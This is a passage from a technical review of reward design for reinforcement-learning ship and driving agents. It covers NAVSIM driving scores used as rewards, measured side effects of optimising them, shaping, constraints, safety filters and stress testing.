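Many training programs stop an episode at the first collision. *ReBound* (2026) explains that, with a common learning method, the value the agent learns then includes only the rewards up to the collision. A crash therefore makes the agent miss out on later rewards if they would have been positive, but lets it avoid them if they would have been negative.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tasks for diagnosing learning programs, includes one in which an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The agent should keep moving if every step earns one point, and end the episode at once if every step loses one.

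Larsen and colleagues' agent can lose points at every step in heavy traffic. With their discount factor of 0.999, losing one point per step for a full episode of 3,500 steps adds up to a discounted loss of about 970 points. If the collision penalty were smaller than that, an agent facing this loss would score better by crashing immediately. The agent's near-zero collision rate after training suggests that it rarely faced this choice or that the penalty was large enough.

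The racing agent with the steering patch receives no collision penalty. Its reward grows with speed and is mostly positive, so a collision punishes it by ending the episode and cutting off future reward. The same design would fail for an agent that expected to lose points over the rest of the episode, because crashing would spare it that loss.

Some designers let the episode continue after a collision. In the ship simulator *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), an agent loses 0.25 points for every step it remains in collision and another 3 if the episode ends that way. If it does nothing to get free, the step penalties add up to −375, so it cannot escape future losses by crashing. But an agent that scrapes along another hull for only 11 steps loses 2.75 points, less than the 3 points it gains for reaching a waypoint.

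## What happened when driving scores became rewards

None of the ship studies described so far trains an agent on one risk index and then scores it on a rival index. Research on road driving comes closer. Many teams evaluate self-driving software on a public benchmark, NAVSIM, and several now use its score as a reward in training. Some have released versions of their software from before and after this training, so other researchers can measure what else changed when the score rose.

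### A score with two gates

NAVSIM contains short scenes from recorded city driving. In each scene a planner, usually a neural network, receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and returns a plan for the next four seconds. A controller steers a simulated car along the plan, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. A program then calculates the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

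PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C)/12

The components run from 0 to 1, and most of them have cut-offs, which *iPad* (2025) lists:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user. Hitting a static object gives 0.5.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road.
- EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered along the route with what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
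- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever less than one second from a collision at constant speed and heading.
- C (comfort) is 0 if the motion exceeds any of several limits, such as 8.37 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

A safe, comfortable plan with 80% progress scores 0.92. If it fails the time-to-collision test, it scores 0.50, and if it leaves the road, it scores 0. The collision (NC) and drivable-area (DAC) scores multiply everything else, so no amount of progress can make up for running into another car. A weighted ship index lacks this protection, although a separate collision penalty partly provides it. The time-to-collision test is closer to the ship measures because it uses the same constant-velocity forecast as time to closest point of approach (TCPA).

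The benchmark's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC)/16

The two new gates check driving direction (DDC) and red lights (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) is also new. History comfort (HC) now also covers the join between the car's recorded motion and the plan, and extended comfort (EC) checks that two consecutive plans produce similar motion. A table in *Driving on Registers* (2026) shows that the older software already calculated driving direction but gave it a weight of zero. The change to a gate is indirect evidence that the benchmark's designers saw a gap in PDMS.

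The new score also has gaps. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car gets full marks for direction if it covers less than 2 m in an oncoming lane within one second, so in principle it could drive on the wrong side at walking pace for the whole four seconds without a penalty. EPDMS also gives the planner full marks on any component where the recorded driver scored zero, according to *PlanWAM* (2026). *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a recorded driver in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. A planner that copied this turn would presumably lose no marks.

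Designers use these scores as rewards with little or no change. In *AdaThinkDrive* (2025), for example, the reward for a plan combines its PDMS with terms for the plan's end point, the output format and the decision about whether to reason before answering.

### Planners before and after optimisation

Zhu and colleagues compared released planners in pairs without retraining them. ReCogDrive (2B and 8B), Qwen-Drive and NoRD had each been trained first to imitate human driving and then with reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS as the reward. Qwen-Drive used a close variant with weights of 6, 4 and 2, plus a reward for staying near the recorded human path.

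The other three pairs involve different kinds of optimisation. DiffusionDrive's second version adds reinforcement learning to the first. One version of GTRS-Dense learned from expert driving and the other from benchmark scores. TOAD leaves a trained network called DrivoR unchanged and searches for plans with a higher predicted score.

The comparison includes several diagnostics that are not included in PDMS. *Heading jitter* adds up the changes in a plan's rate of turn, so a steady curve has almost none. If a plan's eight half-second segments point alternately 1.2° to the left and right of its course, the jitter is 0.50 radians, and if they alternate by 4°, it is 1.68 radians. *Plan-adherence error* is the largest distance between the car's planned and simulated positions.

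The table gives averages over the benchmark's 12,146 standard test scenes. A dagger marks a change that did not pass all of the study's statistical checks.

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS, same plans | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (rad) | Adherence error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.842 → 0.859 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
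| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.987 → 0.985† | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.852 → 0.855† | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75† |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.876 → 0.879† | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.48 → 0.50† | 1.16 → 1.11 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949† | 0.893 → 0.890 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.71 → 0.72 |

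The EPDMS column is close to the experiment that is missing for ships, because it scores the same plans on a different measure. On EPDMS, ReCogDrive-2B kept a little under half of its gain, Qwen-Drive about three-quarters, NoRD nine-tenths, and DiffusionDrive almost none. This is a mild test because the two scores share most of their components.

Zhu and colleagues checked the changes by resampling the scenes 2,000 times. They then did the same with whole driving logs, a stricter test, because scenes from one drive resemble each other. They also ran a signed-rank test, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Resampling whole logs puts ReCogDrive-2B's gain in PDMS between 0.035 and 0.050 and its increase in jitter between 1.07 and 1.31. These intervals describe how much the result varies between drives for one trained network. The study has no data on whether a second training run of the same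 design might behave differently.

Part of the gain was real, at least in simulation. On the benchmark's 450 hard scenes, ReCogDrive-2B stayed on the road 83% of the time before reinforcement learning and 91% afterwards.

### Did the jitter earn anything?

Jagged plans count as an exploit only if the jaggedness itself raises the proxy score. Zhu and colleagues tested this on DiffusionDrive's second version by smoothing its planned positions. This removed 70% to 74% of the heading jitter and changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. In a similar test on Qwen-Drive, they evened out the planned speeds along each path. The largest planned acceleration or deceleration fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and PDMS fell by 0.0002.

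The jitter therefore added almost nothing to these planners' scores. It looks more like a side effect than an exploit, since the score neither rewarded nor penalized it. Nobody has run the smoothing test on ReCogDrive's plans, so its jitter could in principle have raised its score.

The score changes little when plans become more abrupt, largely because the controller smooths abrupt requests before they reach the simulated car. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the car's simulated motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

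### Driving on the wrong side

Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of plans in 37 scenes to test what PDMS misses by leaving out driving direction. One plan in each pair follows the middle of the route, and the other runs at the same speed but 1.75 or 3.5 m to the side. Both stay on the road, cause no collision, make almost the same progress and get identical marks for time to collision and comfort. The shifted plans travel an average of 8.80 m against the direction of traffic, yet the average PDMS of the two groups differs by only 0.00002. If driving direction were a gate in the score, the shifted plans would score 0.797 lower.

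The pairs show what the score allows. Among the trained planners, direction compliance fell by about one percentage point in ReCogDrive-2B and DiffusionDrive, and by less in the others where it fell.

TOAD's search isolates the effect of pursuing the score because the network stays the same. After one round of search on the hard scenes, the plan with the highest predicted PDMS scored 0.008 higher in actual PDMS, but direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91 and EPDMS from 0.809 to 0.795. TOAD normally penalises plans that stray from the network's own proposals instead of simply using the one with the highest predicted PDMS. After ten rounds, the plans it selected this way had a compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the plans with the highest predicted PDMS. When a different version of TOAD searched for a score that included direction, compliance rose slightly on the original scenes,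 from 0.9933 to 0.9944.

Wrong-way driving is the study's best candidate for an observed exploit, since selecting for the score made it more common. But in the matched pairs, it did not raise the score by itself, so it may only accompany something that does, such as cutting a corner to make more progress.

### Comfort limits and tied plans

The comfort test hardly ever affects the result, failing in 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). One of its six checks can never fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. On the hard scenes, DiffusionDrive and the human drivers used only about a third of the permitted range on average, even for the limit they came closest to.

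Ties are common because so many plans pass. DiffusionDrive's second version generates 800 candidate plans per scene, and in 274 of the 450 hard scenes several of them shared the highest PDMS. The average tie involved about 147 plans. Heading jitter among tied plans ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, but PDMS did not rank the smoother ones higher. EPDMS did little better, with ties in 269 scenes.

However, a finer comfort score would not have changed the ranking. Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with three continuous comfort scores, and the second version of DiffusionDrive stayed ahead of the first each time. Under the strictest score, it kept 65% of its lead on the hard scenes. Training a planner on a finer score might change the result, but they did not test this.

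A related effect appeared in another benchmark, nuPlan, with a planner called Plan-R1. In traffic that reacts to the car, reinforcement learning raised the planner's score from 0.810 to 0.877 and its peak forward jerk from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³. The comfort component of the score barely changed. The increase in jerk does not seem serious, since the NAVSIM limit is 4.13 m/s³ and Plan-R1's plans also became smoother and more consistent.

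Safety cut-offs may matter more than comfort limits. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to produce driving plans for any requested score. Li, Liu and colleagues report that high-scoring plans tend to lie at the edge of the yes-or-no safety tests, where extra progress earns points but extra caution does not. At first, requesting a higher score produced worse plans, because plans directed at the edge overshot it. They fixed this by giving the network the time at which each safety problem occurred during a plan, and by adding noise to the training scores. The repair is indirect evidence for the incentive described earlier for ships, where an agent does best just outside a domain.

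A higher PDMS is also harder to interpret near the top of the scale. *DriveZero* (2026) reports 95.8 out of 100 for a planner trained by reinforcement learning with exact knowledge of its surroundings and 94.8 for human drivers. In one scene that Zhu and colleagues illustrate, a visibly weaving plan scored 0.979 and the human drive 0.878, though few people would prefer to ride with the weaving planner.

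### When the controller changes

The tests described so far score a single plan from a recorded situation. In a *closed-loop* test, the car carries out the start of the plan, then the planner makes a new plan from the resulting situation. Zhu and colleagues ran such a test on 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half second for four seconds.

The experiment compared two ways of carrying out the plans. In *tracking*, the usual NAVSIM controller steers a simplified model of a car towards the planned positions. In *playback*, the simulator places the car exactly at its planned position for half a second later, at the planned speed. Everything else stayed the same, including each planner's first plan in every scene. The table shows the average PDMS before and after optimisation.

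| Planner | Tracking | Playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 (+0.218) | 0.688 → 0.452 (−0.236) |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 (+0.158) | 0.690 → 0.490 (−0.200) |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 (+0.136) | 0.787 → 0.398 (−0.388) |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 (+0.186) | 0.516 → 0.672 (+0.156) |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 (+0.073) | 0.761 → 0.854 (+0.093) |

Reinforcement learning helped three of the five planners under one method and seriously harmed them under the other. After training, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 under playback but fell from 66 to 27 under tracking.

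The reversal seems to require repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues had the reinforcement-trained Qwen-Drive carry out its first plan to the end, switching from tracking to playback changed the score by only 0.005.

In an earlier playback run, 83% of Qwen-Drive's saved plans after reinforcement learning had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the simulator used only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan usually set a higher speed for the time when the previous plan had the car slowing down. All seven later plans raised the speed in this way in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning. In one example, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction, although most of its plans included a slowdown.

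Tracking the plans with a controller weakens this cycle. The average upward revision was 0.58 m/s per plan with the controller and 2.17 m/s with playback. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may suppress variations in the plans that would do harm if they reached the car directly, but they have not identified which variations matter.

Tracking is more realistic than playback, because no real car can jump to a planned position, and it is closer to the conditions of NAVSIM scoring. So the playback column alone is not a reliable measure of these planners. With tracking, all five planners improved in closed loop, which is good evidence that optimisation helped. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and a controller working well together is not a failure of the benchmark. But their result means that a higher PDMS doesn't prove the planner itself is better, because the gain may depend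 on the controller and disappear when an engineer replaces it.

### Why NoRD did better

NoRD is the main evidence that rewarding PDMS doesn't have to make driving worse in other ways. Like ReCogDrive, it was trained on PDMS, and it had the largest gain in the study. Its plans became smoother, it kept to the correct side of the road more often, and it improved under both tracking and playback.

NoRD also kept its gain in the benchmark's official two-stage test, where planners work from computer-generated images and many scenes start from altered positions. Its EPDMS rose from 0.178 to 0.257, while the changes for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive were too small to distinguish from zero. On the original scenes, extended comfort fell from 0.76 to 0.33 for ReCogDrive-2B and from 0.81 to 0.34 for Qwen-Drive, which means that their consecutive plans agreed much less often. NoRD's extended comfort rose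 from 0.60 to 0.65.

One explanation is that NoRD had more obvious faults to correct. Its PDMS rose from 0.738 to 0.846, still below ReCogDrive's starting score. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometric account, the proxy and the true reward often rise together at first and diverge only later, so NoRD may have stopped before that point. Its reported progress fits this explanation, rising by 0.091 because more plans passed the gates (92.3%, up from 81.7%). Progress among the passing plans hardly changed, and the average planned speed fell slightly.

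Another explanation is that NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, so it cannot invent a jagged one.

Neither explanation fits all the planners. TOAD started with the highest score and still gained under both methods, so a weak start isn't necessary for a robust gain. TOAD limits how far its plans may stray, which favours the second explanation. But Qwen-Drive's reward also kept it near the human path, and it had the largest reversal. Qwen-Drive's heading jitter had barely risen and its plan-adherence error had improved, so neither diagnostic would have given a warning.

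Settling the question would require training the same planner with and without such limits, and from stronger and weaker starting points. The reversal experiment also covers only four seconds of driving, in scenes chosen because another planner had failed in them, with traffic that does not react. Earlier playback runs with reactive traffic showed losses for the same three planners and gains for NoRD and TOAD, so the non-reactive traffic probably isn't the cause.

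### Scores on other driving tests

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used PDMS as a reward and tested the resulting planner with a different score. They first trained the planner to imitate driving in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in which other vehicles react, then trained it further with one of three rewards. Bench2Drive's driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

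| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Reward: PDMS predicted by a network | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Reward: PDMS calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Reward: rule-based PDMS plus route-following and traffic law | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

With rule-based PDMS as the reward, the driving score rose by more than a third, so the planner learned something useful beyond the reward's formula. But comfort fell by about two-thirds. Across all three rewards, higher driving scores came with lower comfort. PDMS gives comfort a small weight and a generous limit, which could explain the loss, but so could a more decisive driving style. Training a planner with a stricter comfort term would help separate these explanations.

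Chen and colleagues added the route-following term because PDMS also doesn't measure whether a car follows its route. A car that should take a side road can drive safely straight on and still score highly.

Some results on consistency between plans resemble those of Zhu and colleagues. Lian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve recorded human drives that had scored poorly. EPDMS rose from 50.0 to 60.8, with fewer red-light violations and much better lane keeping, but extended comfort fell from 56.6 to 49.3. Li and colleagues reached the highest EPDMS in their comparison (88.9) but the lowest reported extended comfort (65.2). They attribute the low comfort score to a selection step that scores each moment separately.

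*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest general defence of PDMS. It compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the closed-loop driving score. An older measure, the distance between the planned and the human path, had no significant correlation in a similar comparison of seven planners. At least one of the eight, Hydra-MDP, chooses plans with a scorer trained on simulated results, so the correlation held despite some optimisation.

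Progress was the individual component that best predicted the closed-loop ranking, at 0.83, and the collision component was a much weaker predictor, at 0.45. A planner called SafeDrive scored best on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but ranked only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attributed this to penalties for driving too slowly.

This correlation and the paired comparisons measure different things. Planners with a high PDMS tend to be good planners, across designs that also differ in their cameras, networks and training data. This does not show that raising one planner's PDMS improves that planner by a similar amount, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw any causal conclusion. With only eight planners, a few new results could also change the correlation noticeably.

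More recent comparisons are mixed. In *Lao Siji* (2026), DrivoR, the network behind TOAD, had the highest PDMS of six planners but ranked no better than third on any closed-loop benchmark. Two planners that had continued their training in closed loop led on two of those benchmarks, though one uses the simulator in which they trained. The advantage of closed-loop training over training on recorded scenes remained when the plans went to the car without the usual layer of driving software.

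*ExploreVLA* (2026) trained a planner with reinforcement learning on NAVSIM, and the planner then performed competitively in HUGSIM, a reactive simulator not used in training. The paper attributes the planner's remaining weakness mainly to training on recorded situations, which gave it little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. A July 2026 survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, still lists designing rewards that reflect driving quality as one of the field's central open problems.

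### What applies to ships

The findings on omitted factors and flat regions should carry over to ships because they depend on the formula, not the vehicle. The index of Larsen and colleagues takes no account of closing speed, just as PDMS takes no account of driving direction. To test for these problems, a researcher could build matched pairs of ship manoeuvres that differ only in closing speed, or count how many candidate manoeuvres tie for the lowest risk. Both tests need only the published formula and a simulator.

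The playback reversal is less likely to carry over to the ship agents described earlier in the same form. A PDMS reward scores one four-second plan from a recorded situation, so in training the planner never starts from the speed its previous plan produced. The ship agents train over whole episodes. If an agent repeatedly postponed slowing down, the consequences would occur later in the same episode and be included in its return.

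A ship agent's behavior could still depend on how its training vessel responds to steering. An agent trained on a heavy simulated tanker could learn to constantly adjust the steering, which has no ill effect there but causes trouble on a lighter vessel, or on the same tanker when its hold is empty. Adjusting the constants in the risk formula for the new ship would not remove that behavior.

The size of the driving effects is weak evidence about ships, because most of these planners began as competent imitators of people and had good habits to lose, while most ship agents begin by steering randomly. Pham and colleagues' simulator would allow a closer comparison, since it already supports both policies that imitate recorded ships and policies trained on a reward.

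## Repairing the reward and testing the trained agent

Most of the repairs described so far began after an agent behaved badly. The designers added a term, changed a weight or moved a cut-off, then retrained the agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, call this trial-and-error reward design and suggest that it may explain why published driving rewards show few blatant loopholes. The designers presumably removed the obvious ones before publishing.

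Such a patch closes the exploit the designer saw but leaves any that would appear only with longer training, another learning algorithm or unfamiliar traffic. Knox and colleagues therefore treat this kind of patching as a warning sign. They advise designers to use observed behaviour only for improving how the reward measures outcomes or for tuning a separate term that helps the agent learn.

Some of their checks need no trained agent. A designer can take two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way and check whether the reward ranks them that way too. Waltz and Okhrin's square-root penalty probably fails this check, because it can penalize a long, distant pass more than a short, close one. The designer can also calculate the largest collision risk that the reward makes worth taking. For Zhang and colleagues' craft near its goal, this was up to about 69%, which no operator would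 accept.

Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed their checks on shaping, ranking and risk, so a reward can be unsound even if it has no blatant loopholes.

### Shaping with a potential

*Reward shaping* adds reward for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, so that the agent learns faster. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of 19 driving papers. One paper's reward function penalised lane changes, a penalty that would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best result the agent can reach, and that a designer may notice only the faster learning. A risk index is also a form of shaping if the designer only wants the car to arrive without a collision.

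One form of shaping avoids this danger. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the potentials in between cancel out:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the episode's starting state. Shaping then leaves the best policies unchanged, a guarantee called *policy invariance*.

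Suppose the potential is −10 times a risk index. A turn that lowers the index from 0.56 to 0.42 earns about 1.4 points, and turning back loses about 1.4. A weaving craft would gain nothing overall by briefly improving its forecast, and the simulated factory worker would gain nothing by repeatedly approaching the robot. Both results follow from the formula on paper.

Because of the same cancellation, a pass at one metre and a pass at one kilometre receive the same total shaping reward, so shaping with the index cannot make the agent prefer wider passes. If the rest of the reward covers only arrival and collisions, the best policy still need not leave more room than it takes to avoid contact. A designer who wants wide passes has to reward them directly, which brings back the problems of cut-offs and weights.

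Pham and colleagues combine the two approaches in their simulator, JaxNaviSim. Their potential is minus the distance to the goal, in units of 100 m. A vessel that runs out of time 5 km from its goal therefore gets 50 points in the last step, before scaling. The guarantee requires these points, even though they look like a bonus for failing, because without them the total would depend on where the episode ended. Their clearance penalty is not a difference of potentials, and they state that it changes the objective.

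### The index as a limit

Instead of subtracting the index from the reward, a designer can set a limit on it. The agent then maximises its return from the task alone, subject to

J_risk(π) ≤ d

where J_risk is the policy's average risk and d is the limit. A common training method subtracts λ × (J_risk − d) from the return. It raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent stays within it, so the designer no longer has to decide how much fuel a given reduction in risk is worth.

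This prevents the sudden loss of clearance in the earlier calculation with the DCPA score of Larsen and colleagues, where the best clearance fell from 926 m to zero when the detour penalty rose slightly. If the score may not exceed 0.25 in any encounter, the agent has to pass at 910 m or more, however large the detour penalty is. It still gains nothing by passing wider than 910 m, so the threshold remains, as do any errors in the index.

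The standard method limits the average risk, which is weaker than limiting the risk of each encounter. Suppose the average DCPA score must not exceed 0.5 and the agent tries to keep its detours short. It could meet the limit by passing at 666 m every time. It could also meet it by passing at 926 m in 65% of encounters and steering straight at the other ship in the other 35%, which would shorten the average detour to 607 m. A collision penalty would turn the collision courses into narrow misses, but mixing wide and narrow passes would still make the average detour shorter than passing at the same distance every time. This incentive is theoretical. A limit on every encounter removes it, much as penalising the maximum risk instead of the sum stopped the factory exploit.

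### Overriding unsafe actions

A *safety filter* sits between the agent and the ship and corrects actions that it predicts to be unsafe. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, built one for a simulated scale model of a supply ship. The agent proposes a thrust and a turning force. The filter then finds the smallest change to that proposal for which its model predicts that

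- the ship stays a safe distance from every detected obstacle for the next 25 seconds
- the ship ends in a state from which a backup controller could keep it safe.

If the proposal already meets both conditions, the filter leaves it unchanged. Vaaler and colleagues penalized changes to thrust more heavily than changes to turning force, so the filter tends to steer around a hazard instead of slowing down. They report that the filter can also speed up learning.

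The filter blocks exploits that would cause a collision within its horizon, regardless of the reward. But like DCPA, it assumes that target ships hold course and speed, and Vaaler and colleagues rely on a large safety distance to absorb the error. The program may also break the distance limit when it would otherwise have no solution.

If an agent loses no reward when a filter corrects its actions, training does not discourage it from proposing dangerous ones. Vaaler and colleagues therefore penalize corrections in the reward. The filter can then become another proxy for safety, because an agent could in theory score best by proposing actions that the filter only just accepts.

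Pham and colleagues measured how much difference a filter can make. They began with policies that imitate recorded ships in four Singapore anchorages, then trained them further with two reinforcement learning methods on a reward that included collision and clearance penalties. The further training raised the share of vessels reaching their goals by up to 8.1 percentage points and changed collision rates by at most 1.4 percentage points.

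Every ten seconds, their filter checks the policy's planned actions against a 160-second forecast that assumes nearby ships hold a constant velocity. If the hulls would overlap, the filter switches to whichever alternative, such as slowing down or turning, makes the most progress without an overlap. If every option leads to an overlap, it picks the one with the largest predicted clearance.

| Anchorage group | Collisions, without → with filter | Goals reached | Median closest clearance |
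|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 20.4% → 1.1% | 89.4% → 89.6% | 87.8 → 90.3 m |
| AESPA | 45.1% → 3.4% | 93.1% → 92.6% | 8.5 → 31.6 m |
| AEPBC | 27.8% → 1.9% | 89.8% → 90.6% | 56.0 → 63.9 m |
| AWW | 25.4% → 2.3% | 77.7% → 81.5% | 79.9 → 84.2 m |

The filter prevented more than 90% of collisions with almost no reduction in goals reached. It did not restore ordinary clearances everywhere, though. In AESPA, the recorded ships had a median closest clearance of 76 m, more than twice that of the filtered policy. The filter accepts any plan in which the hulls do not overlap, even if the ships pass one metre apart.

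The filter may perform worse at sea than in this experiment. The simulator does not model a ship's inertia, so some of the filter's escapes may require slowing down or turning faster than a large ship can. The filter also stops reducing collisions when the measured positions have independent errors of 10 m or more at each step. The IMO's radar standard allows distance errors of 30 m, but a radar tracker smooths its measurements, so its errors are not independent from one step to the next.

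### Training against violations of formal rules

A designer can also keep the reward and change the encounters. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* does this with traffic rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. For example, once a crossing encounter has lasted 60 seconds, a ship that must give way has another 75 seconds to turn at least 20° to starboard, and 150 seconds to get off the collision course.

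The logic also gives each trajectory a margin that measures how far it is from breaking the rule. During training, a search program looks for movements of the target ship that minimize this margin. The target ship must follow its own rules, so it cannot cause the violation by breaking them. The agent trains on the resulting encounters, and the program keeps replacing old ones as the agent's behaviour changes.

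The experiment compared agents trained on random encounters with agents trained using one of three search algorithms. There were ten agents of each kind, all trained with the same reward for 20 million steps. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the three algorithms.

| Test result | Random encounters: ordinary training | Random encounters: search-based training | Searched-out encounters: ordinary training | Searched-out encounters: search-based training |
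|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters that triggered a rule | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Compliance, all encounters | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Compliance when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

Most of the difference between the ordinary agents and those with search-based training does not show up in the overall compliance rate on random encounters, because an encounter that never triggers a rule counts as compliant. Nearly four-fifths of the ordinary agents' encounters were of this kind. When a rule did apply, these agents broke it more than twice as often as the agents with search-based training.

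The search-based agents have an advantage in the last two columns because the searched-out encounters came from their own training. The random encounters came from the process used to train the ordinary agents, so the search-based agents' higher compliance on the random encounters is the stronger evidence that the method works.

The improvement came with a drop in how often agents reached their goals on random encounters, from 75.1% for the ordinary agents to 44.3–46.7% for the search-based agents. The time limit may explain part of this gap. The goal is roughly 8 to 12 km away and an episode lasts 20 minutes, so a straight run at 10 m/s, the fastest speed without a penalty, takes about 13 to 20 minutes. A long detour could easily make the ship late.

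The ordinary agents also earned a higher total reward on these encounters, mainly by reaching more goals, so the reward ranked the less compliant agents higher. This reversal occurred between trained ship agents, and the paper reports cases in which an agent made no avoiding manoeuvre and headed for its goal at the risk of a collision. The reversal is not a clear exploit, because the designers also wanted the agents to reach their goals.

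Search-based training makes it harder for an agent to do well by neglecting rare encounters, but it does not repair the rule itself. An agent gains nothing from this rule by turning 40° instead of 20°, and it can avoid the rule by ending an encounter in under 60 seconds. The experiments also cover only two ships, because applying the same rules to several ships at once can force a ship to break one of the rules.

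### Using a risk measure to choose encounters

*Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* uses the manoeuvre count to choose training encounters and rewards the agent only for the outcome. The program calculates the risk before the agent acts, so the agent cannot lower it by steering. An error in the risk measure can waste training time, but it does not directly reward the wrong manoeuvre.

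Random encounters teach so little, according to the paper, because few of them are useful for training: in a sample of 64,000, about 36% had zero risk and another 24% were already unavoidable collisions by this measure. The researchers instead generated five million encounters and drew from them according to risk. They trained 21 agents with different mixtures of risk levels and numbers of obstacles, and tested them all on the same 2,000 encounters.

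Agents trained on more dangerous encounters, or with more obstacles, generally did better. A conventionally trained agent succeeded in only 70–75% of the tests. It also had longer episodes and a different reward, so the comparison among the 21 agents is better evidence that the choice of encounters matters. Training only on a narrow band of risk gave worse results, and the paper recommends covering every risk level with an emphasis on the high ones.

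The manoeuvre count still influences what the agent practises. Neither the count nor the training encounters allow for obstacles that turn. The reward also doesn't account for near misses, and in one published example the agent with the most demanding training narrowly missed one of two obstacles.

### Attacking the finished system

Passing a fixed set of tests may show only that a repair fits those tests. *Adaptive stress testing* trains an attacker to find failures. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, the attacker directs two target ships and does not need access to the internals of the program it attacks, so the same method could test a trained neural network.

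The system under attack follows simple rules. It picks the most threatening target ship using TCPA, DCPA and closing speed, reduces the throttle to half, and turns by a fixed angle to starboard. It can respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about. They then changed only the direction of the turn, from starboard to port.

| Attacker's training | System attacked | Collisions in 100 cases |
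|---|---|---|
| Against the starboard-turning system | Turns to starboard | 68 |
| The same, with 4 million more steps | Turns to starboard | 70 |
| Against the starboard-turning system | Turns to port | 19 |
| The first attacker, retrained against both | Either version | 55 |

Turning to port looks like a large safety improvement when tested against the unchanged attacker, although it is usually the wrong response under the COLREGs. The attacker had learned to exploit starboard turns, so much of its method stopped working when the ship turned the other way. Retraining the attacker for another 10 million steps recovered 36 of the 49 percentage points it had lost. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from a mismatch between the attacker and the new system.

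The remaining gap is harder to interpret. The port-turning system could be slightly more robust, or the attacker could have lost some skill by having to learn both versions, since its success against the original system also fell to 55%. Training a new attacker against only the port-turning system would help distinguish between these explanations.

Repairs to a reward have the same problem. If a designer reruns the encounters that exposed an exploit, a good result shows that this exploit no longer works but gives little evidence about new ones, so each repair needs a fresh search. That takes a lot of computing time, as most training runs in the study took about five days or longer on 64 processor cores.

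The success rates are not estimates of danger at sea. The attacker was trained and tested on the same 100 traffic cases, and in some of them the target ships were too slow or too far away to cause a collision. The published limits restrict how sharply the target ships can turn but do not require them to follow the COLREGs, so some collisions may have been unavoidable for any system.

### Measures kept out of training

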